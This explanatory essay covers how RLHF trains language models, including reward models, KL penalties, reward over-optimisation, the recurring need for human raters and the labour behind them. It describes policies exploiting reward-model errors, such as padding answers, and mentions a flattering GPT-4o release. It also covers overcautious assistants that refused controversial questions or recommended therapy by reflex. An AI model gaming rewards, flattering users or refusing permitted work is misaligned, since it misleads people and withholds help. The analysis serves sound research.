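# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and its limits as a substitute for understanding

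## What does reinforcement learning from human feedback do to a model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's choices between its answers. People compare answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer, and a second model learns to predict their picks. Developers then train the first model to write answers that the second one scores highly. Researchers developed the method on Atari games and simulated robots, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied it to language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. RLHF became widely known with ChatGPT in 2022, and developers still use it in 2026 as one of several training stages.

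Reinforcement learning from human feedback is attractive because people only have to recognise a good answer, without having to define one. Relying on this kind of judgement also raises doubts. A model might learn which answers people like without understanding why those answers are right, and its developers might get the behaviour they wanted while knowing very little about how the model produces it internally. Both gaps are called a lack of understanding. How far rewarded behaviour can make up for either depends first on what the training changes.

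### A model that continues text

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. During pretraining, its developers run it over a large amount of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside the network, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The training text for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, contains more than ten trillion tokens, according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and includes web pages, source code, reference works and text written by other models. To write something, the model draws a token from its probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

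A pretrained model contains a lot of information but is awkward to use. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, a textbook on the method, shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order about faith-based organisations and what looks like a search query about plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, responds to the same words with two sentences that name Bush and give the dates of his presidency. A pretrained model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may well continue by asking for the capital of Germany, since a web page could easily contain a list of quiz questions.

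Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, attribute language models' failures to follow instructions to their training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. More knowledge doesn't remove this difference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model of human text and a good assistant should both know about it, but the model of text should reproduce it about half the time, while the assistant should never assert it.

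### Examples first, then choices

The first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. People write good replies to a range of prompts (the text a user types), and the developers continue the same next-token training on those replies. The model then answers questions instead of extending them. Ouyang's team at OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for its InstructGPT models, which set the pattern for most later work.

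Imitation requires somebody to write every example, which takes skill and time when the request is hard. It also trains the model towards one particular text, token by token, without showing it a worse reply to avoid. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing the good one, so the second step relies on judgement instead. Developers have the SFT model write several answers to each prompt and ask paid raters which they prefer. Each recorded choice is a preference comparison. Ouyang and colleagues saved labour by having raters rank between four and nine answers at once, since a ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons.

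Reinforcement learning requires a score for every answer the model tries, and human raters could not score them all. Developers therefore train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers in the raters' place.

### Turning choices into scores

The stand-in is the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers usually build it from the SFT model by replacing the final layer, which produces next-token probabilities, with one that produces a score. It can be much smaller than the model it is used to train. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train language models with up to 175 billion.

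Raters never supply numbers of this kind, though, only choices, so something has to connect the two. The usual connection is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. Scores of 2.0 and 0.5 leave a gap of 1.5; e^−1.5 is about 0.22, and 1 divided by 1.22 is about 0.82. On those scores, then, a rater should prefer A about 82% of the time.

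Training uses the formula in reverse. The developers know the raters' choices but not the scores, so they adjust the reward model until the formula gives those choices high probability. The loss, which training minimizes, is the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss on this pair is 0.20 if the rater picked A and 1.70 if the rater picked B. In the second case, the adjustment moves the two scores closer together, or reverses their order if raters made the same kind of choice in enough similar pairs.

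The 82% example is not especially noisy compared with real data. Two raters who each follow that probability independently would agree about 70% of the time, close to the 73% agreement that Ouyang and colleagues measured among the raters who produced their training data.

The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 predict the same 82% as any other pair 1.5 apart, so the comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point by convention, and they set the average score of the human-written examples to 0. A reward of 2 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

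### What a comparison records and what it leaves out

Suppose somebody asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and a rater prefers answer A to answer B. The record contains the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice. The rater may have chosen A because it names the interaction between the drugs, because it was kinder, or because B was long and the rater was near the end of a shift, but the record would be the same in each case. The reward model learns from many such records which features of the text go with being preferred. If the preferred answers are usually both accurate and confident in tone, the model has little evidence of which feature led raters to choose them.

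Being chosen also doesn't mean an answer is good. As Lambert notes, it is often only better than the others shown, and every answer to a prompt may be wrong.

Strength of preference is mostly lost too. Some rating screens offer a scale, for example eight points from A being far better to B being far better, but developers commonly reduce the result to A or B before they train the reward model. When Bradley–Terry is fitted to many such choices, the score gaps reflect how many raters agree, not how strongly they feel. If 99 raters in 100 slightly prefer a neater layout over many similar pairs, the fitted gap is the natural logarithm of 99, about 4.6. If 60 in 100 notice a dangerous error in a dosage and mark the answer down for it, the gap is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.4. In this example, the neater layout adds more than ten times as much to the score as the safe dose.

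The comparison about the two medicines also doesn't show how to answer in cases the rater never saw, such as a question from a pharmacist, a parent asking about a child, or a patient who mentions a third drug halfway through the conversation. A rater who chose A for a good reason could probably say immediately what should change in each case, but the reward model scores answers by their resemblance to texts it has seen. Richer feedback, such as marks on particular passages or written comments, is more complicated to collect, and Lambert describes it as less explored.

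### Reinforcement learning against the score

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives rewards, and shifts towards whatever earned more. Here the system is the language model, called the policy when seen as a rule that gives every possible answer to a prompt some probability. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model. For each prompt, it writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters to make answers with better-than-expected scores more likely and others less likely. InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts and no human labels at this stage, so the raters influenced it only through the reward model.

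Training a model only to maximise the reward model's score would ruin it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that the optimal policy would then put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, however close the other scores were. This would happen even if the reward model captured human preferences perfectly. In experiments, models trained this way produce repetitive and less fluent text. The reward model is also far from perfect. It was trained on answers similar to the SFT model's, so its scores become less reliable as the policy's answers move away from those, and at some point higher scores go with worse answers, which is called over-optimisation.

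Developers therefore charge the policy for moving. The objective becomes

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the answers the policy now gives. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed. The larger the number β, the less the policy moves away from the original model to gain reward.

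This problem has an exact solution. For a given prompt, the best policy takes each answer's starting probability, multiplies it by e^(reward/β), and then divides everything by the same total so that the probabilities again add up to 1:

new probability = starting probability × e^(reward/β) / total

Take a prompt with only three possible answers.

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Result with β = 1 | Result with β = 0.5 |
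|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Second | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Third | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

With β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the starting probabilities by these gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing each product by their total, about 2.15, gives the fourth column. The third answer has the highest reward but still comes second because its starting probability was so low. Halving β squares the multipliers, to 1, 7.39 and 54.6, and the third answer then has two thirds of the probability.

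The policy with β = 1 doesn't give the third answer every time because the penalty would outweigh the reward. The reward would be 2, but raising the answer's probability from 0.1 to 1 would incur a penalty equal to the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.30, for a net score of −0.30. The unchanged model scores 0.5. The mixture in the table scores about 0.77, the highest of any mixture.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as a case of Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs on new evidence. The starting model serves as the prior belief and the reward serves as the evidence. They also argue that RLHF works more by keeping the model close to a well-chosen target distribution than by pursuing reward, and that "reinforcement learning" is a poor description of it. The Bayesian reading helps show how much of the finished model was there at the start, even if one rejects the renaming.

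The same formula also allows a simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO). In DPO, Rafailov and colleagues train the policy directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO aims for the same optimum as RLHF and learns from the same kind of data, so it also misses whatever comparisons leave out.

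### Reweighting what the model could already say

At the optimum, RLHF multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that depends on its reward, so an answer with a starting probability of zero would stay at zero however high its reward. RLHF therefore changes how often the model gives answers it could already have given.

A language model gives nearly every string of text some probability, so in principle a large enough reward can make any of them likely. With β = 1, an answer that starts with a probability of one in a million needs a reward about 13 points higher to become as likely as one that starts at 0.6. The formula also leaves out a practical limit, which is that the policy has to produce an answer before anything can reward it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a model that was supposed to learn to issue search queries. Its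 queries were malformed, every attempt failed the format check in the same way, and the reward stayed flat. After a short round of SFT on a few hundred well-formed examples, some attempts passed, and reinforcement learning could then amplify those with the same reward as before.

Amplifying an ability the model already has can look like creating a new one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) warns that when the starting model rarely produces a good answer, training can make that answer common and raise benchmark scores, so that the model seems to have learned something it couldn't do before. Giving the starting model more tries is a way to check. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied this check to a small mathematics model, using 29 school-level word problems that the model got wrong before reinforcement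 learning and right after it. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved these problems less than a quarter of the time when sampled once, but it solved all 29 within 64 samples.

Those experiments used automatic checks of correctness instead of human raters, and whether that kind of training adds new capability is more contested. The same study found that a further 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, which it describes as a modest but real gain in reasoning. *MATH-Beyond* (2025), a benchmark of problems that the starting models fail, also reports only a modest expansion in what models can solve after reinforcement learning. By contrast, the agent trained in *KARL* (2026), a model that acts over many steps with tools, does better with two attempts at a problem than its starting model does with sixteen. *KARL* presents this as direct evidence of new capability, but sixteen attempts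 is few compared with the 64 allowed in the mathematics study and the 1,024 in *MATH-Beyond*. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) uses a strict definition of expansion, which requires a problem that the starting model could not solve with any number of tries. A finite experiment can show that the starting model is unlikely to solve a problem, but it can't prove that more tries would fail.

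In the RLHF Book, Lambert similarly expects light training after pretraining to draw out what is already in the model, but he expects this account to fail for the heavy reinforcement learning now common at the frontier. To show how much later training can draw out, he likens the pretrained model to the chassis of a racing car, from which a good team can get much more speed over a season. He also reports that one small open model's benchmark average rose from 35 to 48 when its makers redid only the later training. His distinction seems right, and classic RLHF, in which a KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, counts as light training.

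Reweighting a model's answers can change its behavior substantially. Raising an answer's probability from 10% to 66% can be the difference between a model that usually misleads people and one that usually doesn't. The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on one prompt changes the answers to others. Only experiments, not the formula, can show how those answers change and whether the change follows the reason raters liked an answer or some surface feature of it.

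### RLHF among the other stages in 2026

Developers call all training after pretraining "post-training", and RLHF is now only part of it, and not the largest part. The other main method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The policy still learns by trial and error, much as in RLHF, but the reward comes from an automatic check of correctness, such as a known answer to a mathematics problem or a unit test, a small program that tests whether code does its job.

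Developers tend to prefer automatic checks to human preferences where such checks exist. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the project skipped RLHF because every prompt in its reinforcement learning data had an unambiguous check, so it didn't need a reward model whose noise could have overwhelmed the training. *What Broke & Why* adds that preference training shapes taste well but correctness poorly, and that projects built on checkable tasks often leave it out. But many requests, such as one for a letter of condolence, have no such check. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), reward models built on preferences apply almost anywhere but can be opaque, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need an outcome that a machine can check.

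A growing number of methods fall between human feedback and verifiable rewards. In AI feedback, a model compares or scores answers in place of a person, usually following written principles. In a related method, a model judges an answer on each criterion in an explicit rubric, and the results are combined into a single reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists this method as a third kind of reinforcement learning, alongside human feedback and verifiable rewards.

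Published recipes show how the balance between training stages has shifted. Tülu 3, an open model from late 2024, went through SFT on about a million examples, then preference training on about a million pairs, then a small run of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on some 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1, which made reasoning models of this type popular in 2025, reversed this emphasis. It went through large-scale reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards first, then training near the end that combined reward models of human preference with more reasoning problems to refine the result. Even so, its reinforcement learning used only about 5% as much computing time as pretraining, a share that Lambert says has since been growing across the field.

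The largest companies disclose less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that its models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, and that work on the model's alignment (getting it to behave as intended) ranged from the make-up of the pretraining data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes post-training aimed at the values in the company's constitution, its written account of how Claude should behave. It also lists "preference selection" among the jobs for which Anthropic still uses crowd workers. According to Lambert, no one outside the companies knows how much of the preference data behind the newest models comes from such workers and how much comes from other models.

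## Why does the human labour have to continue?

A policy can train against a reward model's scores without new human ratings, but developers have still gone back to raters repeatedly, for four reasons. The policy's answers drift away from those the reward model learned from. Hard optimisation exploits the reward model's errors. Models gain abilities and uses that nobody has rated. And companies change their minds about what a good answer is.

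Drift and exploitation arise while a single model trains, and a developer who is satisfied with a small improvement could avoid most of both by stopping early. Even if training had gone perfectly, the developer would need raters again when the model was put to new uses or norms changed.

### Ratings go stale

The problem of drift appeared with the method. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one that better fitted a short description of the task. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots nearly matched agents that had access to the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, with mixed results. A contractor needed three to five seconds for a typical pair, so the longest experiment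 used only about five hours of human time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one game required about $36 of labour at the US minimum wage and $25 of computing.

People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did, but the timing of that feedback mattered. In one test, a program stood in for the contractors and always chose the clip with the higher game score. When it supplied all its comparisons at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the game's goal. In Pong, a version of table tennis, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. Early clips come from an agent that can barely play, so they presumably contain plenty of evidence that missing the ball is bad but very little about how to beat an opponent.

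The main experiments therefore collected human comparisons throughout training, at a rate inversely proportional to the time elapsed. The demand for labour falls over time but never reaches zero, because each doubling of the training time takes as many new comparisons as the doubling before it.

Language models have the same difficulty in another form. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an early assistant. The raters had mostly compared answers from weaker models, so the data contained few excellent answers. But a policy trained to score highly produces the kind of answers that are rare in the reward model's training data. Anthropic therefore had raters compare answers from its best current policy, added these comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model and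 a new policy, and repeated the process. The paper proposes doing this "indefinitely". Anthropic updated the models roughly weekly for about five weeks, adding 22,000 comparisons to the 96,000 it already had about helpfulness.

More data usually helps, whatever its age, so Bai and colleagues also compared two policies trained on equal amounts. One trained on about 44,000 comparisons of answers from the original model. The other trained on the same number, split equally among the original model, a model that wrote several answers and showed the best-scoring one, and the weekly updates. Raters clearly preferred the second policy. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the raters probably improved as the project went on, which may account for some of the difference.

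Comparing answers also got harder as the model improved, because two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. Anthropic's final reward model predicted 74% of the raters' choices between the original model's answers, but only 67% of their choices between answers from the weekly updates.

Meta did the same on a larger scale. For *Llama 2* (2023), it collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of its chat model. Meta explained that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy if it isn't trained on answers from the newest version, so the company gathered fresh comparisons with the latest models before each round of tuning. But it stopped buying example answers for supervised fine-tuning after 27,540. An example written by a person doesn't go out of date when the model changes, whereas a comparison concerns two particular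 answers that the model may no longer give. A year later, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported six rounds, each with new comparisons.

Developers have said less about their more recent practice. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what companies disclose, found no information on how much preference data Anthropic had collected for its later models. Lambert gives the fullest recent account and calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process.

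As Lambert describes the business in 2026, a vendor typically delivers comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks, and a smaller contract costs around $500,000. Buyers expect to discard a larger share of the early batches while they sort out the instructions, and hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. The answers being compared should come from the current family of models. Data that the buyer can't use for training right away often goes stale, and Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that no final model used. He also says the need for fresh data is not well documented. The case for it in 2026 therefore rests more on the older experiments and practitioners' experience than on anything the leading companies have published about their newest models.

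### Hard optimisation finds the errors

Training pushes the policy towards answers that the reward model scores highly. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and the harder the developer optimises for high scores, the more overrated answers the policy produces.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this happens. Using people would have required a huge number of ratings, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimised against the smaller models while tracking the large model's scores.

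They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-n changes no parameters, but always keeping the top answer still shifts the probabilities of what comes out, and the shift has an exact size: the KL divergence from the original model is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of the KL divergence, which serves as a measure of distance from the starting model. Their curves for true quality, counted from the starting model's level, are

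best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the results. They differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, α gives the rate of improvement near the start and β the rate at which errors eat it up.

With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-n curve goes like this.

| Distance d | α − βd | True quality |
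|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | −0.2 | −2.4 |

True quality peaks at d = 5 and returns to its starting level at d = 10. Beyond that, the selected answers are worse than those of an unoptimised model. Meanwhile, the score from the smaller reward model, the only one a real developer would have, keeps rising.

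These values make the arithmetic easy but overstate how well the method works. Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. The largest run by Gao and colleagues used 60,000, which gives a d of about 3.2. They saw true quality decline within the range they could test, so the real constants for their weaker reward models must have been less favourable. That run was also a good test of the formula, because they had chosen it after seeing results only up to n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning has no comparable ceiling on d, since each step builds on the one before.

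Answer length shows how the decline happens. Suppose the longer answers that raters saw were usually better. The reward model may learn the rule that longer is always better, which does no harm while answers stay within the usual range. The policy then learns to write at lengths where the rule no longer holds. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments, where optimised models wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

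The obvious technical fixes don't solve the problem. In these experiments, a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve quality at any given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Dropping the separate reward model doesn't help much either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that do this, such as DPO, and found that the same formula described them well.

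More comparisons help, but with steeply falling returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either ln M or K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If a developer goes from 10,000 comparisons to a million, the square root of ln M rises from about 3.0 to 3.7, so a hundred times the labour yields about 22% more improvement. The formula closely fitted their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons from a simulated rater.

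That result assumes that the developer chooses which pairs to compare without knowing anything about which answers are good. It therefore applies when the developer keeps collecting ratings of its starting model. New ratings of an improved policy don't meet the assumption, because earlier ratings have already steered that policy towards better answers.

Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of such a refresh. If a developer retrains the reward model between rounds, each round starts a new curve and the gains add up. Suppose, again for illustration, that α = 1 and β = 0.4 in the reinforcement learning formula. A single run to d = 8 goes well past its peak and ends at a true quality of about 1.3. Two runs of distance 4, with new comparisons in between, reach about 3.6. The calculation assumes that the constants stay the same in every round and that distances add.

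A simulation suggests that repeated rounds of new ratings reduce over-optimisation but don't eliminate it. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) took a small language model through four full rounds, with a larger reward model in place of human raters. Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round, which supports going back for more ratings. But for most of the methods they tried, the gains faded after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth under every design. Adding each round's comparisons to all the earlier ones worked far better than the alternatives, so old ratings keep some value even when they are no longer sufficient.

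These experiments with simulated raters all treat the rater's judgments as correct and measure only how far the reward model departs from them. Real raters make mistakes, and asking them again doesn't correct the ones they make consistently.

### Abilities and uses nobody rated

Raters can only compare answers to requests that somebody thought to make, and a reward model can fail on other kinds of request. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that a reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. This makes sense, since the most helpful answer to a request for burglary tips is also the most harmful. A reward model trained on both kinds learned to handle both, but Anthropic first had to collect some 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

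When a company's chatbot begins to draft contracts or analyse accounts, the company has no guarantee that a reward model trained on ratings of recipes and cover letters will judge the new work accurately. Accuracy on unfamiliar prompts varies and has to be tested by experiment. If reward models were always accurate on such prompts, new uses would no longer create demand for raters.

New abilities also change what a rater has to know. The prompts and answers in Llama 3's preference data were longer on average than those for Llama 2, which Meta took as a sign that it was training on more complex tasks. According to Lambert, the other main uses of human data now are writing prompts for training and working on tasks at the limit of what models can do. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine, which appeared in Chinese on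 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Some of them had to find that limit by writing "stumpers", requests that make the model fail. One retail specialist tried to make models fail by asking for an inventory dashboard.

This kind of work gets harder each time it succeeds. Once training on the questions that stumped the model has fixed a weakness, someone has to find another, and the people who could find weaknesses last year may not be able to this year.

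### Companies change their minds

A stored comparison records a choice made under a particular set of instructions. Meta's raters for Llama 2 worked from separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. Meta also excluded from its safety data every pair in which the rater had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed people would prefer the safer answer. That policy was reasonable, and it shaped the reward model. If Meta had later decided that its chatbot refused too much, a reward model trained on the old comparisons would still have reflected the old policy.

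At one stage, Anthropic's models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, for instance by recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this partly to the instructions given to raters. To explore the models' weaknesses, Anthropic had told raters on the harmlessness task to choose the more harmful of two answers. The resulting data showed plenty about what to avoid but almost nothing about how to reply thoughtfully to a dangerous request, for example by explaining the danger and trying to talk the person out of it. Using more helpfulness prompts in training solved part of the problem. For the rest, Anthropic planned to collect new data in which raters chose the best answer.

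Decisions of this kind can also follow a release, as when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025.

The evidence for this fourth cause consists of individual cases, with no measurements like the curves for over-optimisation. The problem is not unique to RLHF, because a company that changes its policy has to retrain its model whatever method it uses. But comparisons are particularly hard to update because they spread the policy over many thousands of separate choices, leaving no single sentence to edit. A developer can discard the comparisons that conflict with the new rule, pay people to judge them again, or have a model judge them by written principles.

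### Who does the work now

The early studies used only a few raters, who needed little preparation. At one point in Anthropic's project, about 20 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, had produced about 80% of the data. Anthropic chose which raters to keep by reading samples of their conversations, and it let the raters decide what "helpful" meant.

Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals to produce training data, hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, about 80% of them in the United States, according to Fortune (2026). Some work ten hours a week and others forty or more. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Star, reported that by August 2026 Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. Scale AI, a competitor, says it has more than 700,000 people with degrees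 on its roster. Mercor's valuation reached $10 billion in 2025. In July 2026, Nieva reported in *Empresa de etiquetado de datos con IA, Mercor, busca recaudar 500 mdd* (2026) that the company was seeking money at a valuation of $20 billion.

According to Dzieza, AI companies turned to specialists because chatbots trained on ordinary ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much professional work. Programming was the exception, because code can be checked automatically. Because no such check exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, the companies began paying professionals to write detailed rubrics for such work. Other specialists grade answers against rubrics, write example answers, or write out their reasoning step by step for a model to learn from. Some spend days acting out an imaginary company, with emails, minutes and forecasts, so that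 a model can practise inside it.

Much of this is no longer RLHF in the strict sense, since a lawyer who writes a rubric isn't comparing two answers. The older kind of work also continues. One of Dzieza's interviewees, whom he calls Katya, judged chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the answers followed instructions. But industry-wide figures can't show how many people are doing RLHF, and the workers themselves often can't tell whether they are, because they know their projects by code names and the customer as "the client".

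Advertised pay varies widely. Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) found platforms recruiting specialists at $100 an hour or more, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that rate for civil rights attorneys. Neither figure is an average. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks public listings, compared the rates platforms offered US residents for work in law, medicine and finance on 4 December 2026. The typical advertised rate ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another.

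An hourly rate is also a poor guide to income if the hours are uncertain. Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined and was then cancelled. On a later one, workers dropped whatever they were doing when a message announced new tasks, and raced to claim them before they ran out. A third was nearly identical to the first but harder, and paid $8 an hour less. Almost everyone Dzieza interviewed described the same pattern of rising demands, shorter time limits and lower pay. Monitoring software timed one scriptwriter to the second, and he began switching it off and finishing tasks unpaid to avoid looking slow. The companies say they need the software to record hours accurately and prevent cheating.

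Dzieza's interviewees were not a random sample, and people with grievances may be more willing to talk. But their accounts agree with *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, and the advocacy group TechEquity. The report lists low wages, unpaid training, time spent waiting for work and a lack of benefits among US data workers, though a union has its own interest in the matter. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) helps explain why people accept the terms. It describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, new graduates with advanced degrees and people with full-time jobs who do this work in the evenings.

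These conditions can affect the data as well as the workers. The companies forbid the use of AI, which is the "cheating" they worry about, because they are selling human expertise. When the retail specialist's time limit fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half, she turned off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write questions that they couldn't answer. She then had another chatbot make the result sound more human. Buyers of such data may be paying specialist rates for text that a model wrote.

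### Training a model and watching over it

The labour described so far recurs with each new model or round of training, not with each use. Meta's 1.4 million comparisons would have cost the same whether the chatbot answered a thousand questions or a billion. Once training ends, the policy produces answers without the reward model or the raters. Even during training, people see only a small part of what the model does.

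RLHF doesn't require anyone to read every reply before it reaches the customer, or to approve every action before the model takes it. A hospital might still want a pharmacist to check what a model says about drug interactions, because a mistake could kill someone and nobody knows exactly how the model will behave in cases the raters never saw. Whether the hospital needs the pharmacist depends on how reliable the model is and how much harm an error would do, however the developer trained it.

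The two kinds of labour can look alike, particularly when users do the rating, because they are already looking at the answer and may seem to be supervising the chatbot. Lambert notes that many applications ask people to mark an answer with a thumb up or down, or to choose between two answers in the middle of a conversation. Some developers use those choices to train later models, and others only to compare the models they have. The chatbot would work just as well if everyone ignored the buttons, and a click does not change the model a person is using unless the developer trains it again.

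## Can AI feedback take over the raters' work?

AI feedback can take over much of the labelling without changing the rest of RLHF. According to Lambert, developers first used it to choose the better answer in a pair, then to evaluate finished models, and more recently to supply rewards in areas where no automatic check exists. Someone still has to write the grading model's instructions and check how well it follows them.

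### Written principles in place of comparisons

Anthropic's early assistant needed more than 40,000 human comparisons to learn harmlessness. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to get the same result using about ten written principles and no such comparisons.

The developers start with an assistant trained only on comparisons of helpfulness, which therefore goes along with almost anything. In the first stage, the assistant receives a request that a crowdworker wrote to provoke bad behaviour, such as one for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and it recommends an app for the job. It then receives a standard instruction to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply, and writes that breaking into the network would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be a crime. Instructed to rewrite the reply, it advises against the idea. The cycle can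 repeat several times, with a principle drawn at random each time. The developers then fine-tune a pretrained model on the final versions, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning except that a model wrote the examples.

This stage also makes good answers common enough for reinforcement learning to find and reward them. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a model answers a multiple-choice question about which one better fits one of the principles. Its choices are combined with human comparisons about helpfulness, and the remaining steps are the same as in RLHF.

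Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human harmlessness labels. But the two sets of labels followed different policies. Raters had previously rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, which produced an assistant that often refused controversial questions. Crowdworkers in the new evaluation had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the change of policy rather than the change of labeller.

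AI feedback makes it much cheaper to change the standards a model is trained on. A company that changes its mind about refusals can rewrite a sentence in the written principles and have the model label everything again, and Bai and colleagues list this among their reasons for developing the method. The principles are also short enough to read, whereas nobody can read tens of thousands of comparisons and summarize the preferences in them.

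A principle can be readable without being precise. Under one principle, the grading model had to choose the less harmful answer, then the one that a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would more likely give. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2024) objects that these virtues can conflict, and that choosing the less harmful of two answers tolerates harm in both. The second objection also applies to human comparisons, but the first is more specific to AI feedback. The people who wrote the principle never said which virtue takes priority, so when politeness and ethics favor different answers, the grading model decides between them in every label it produces.

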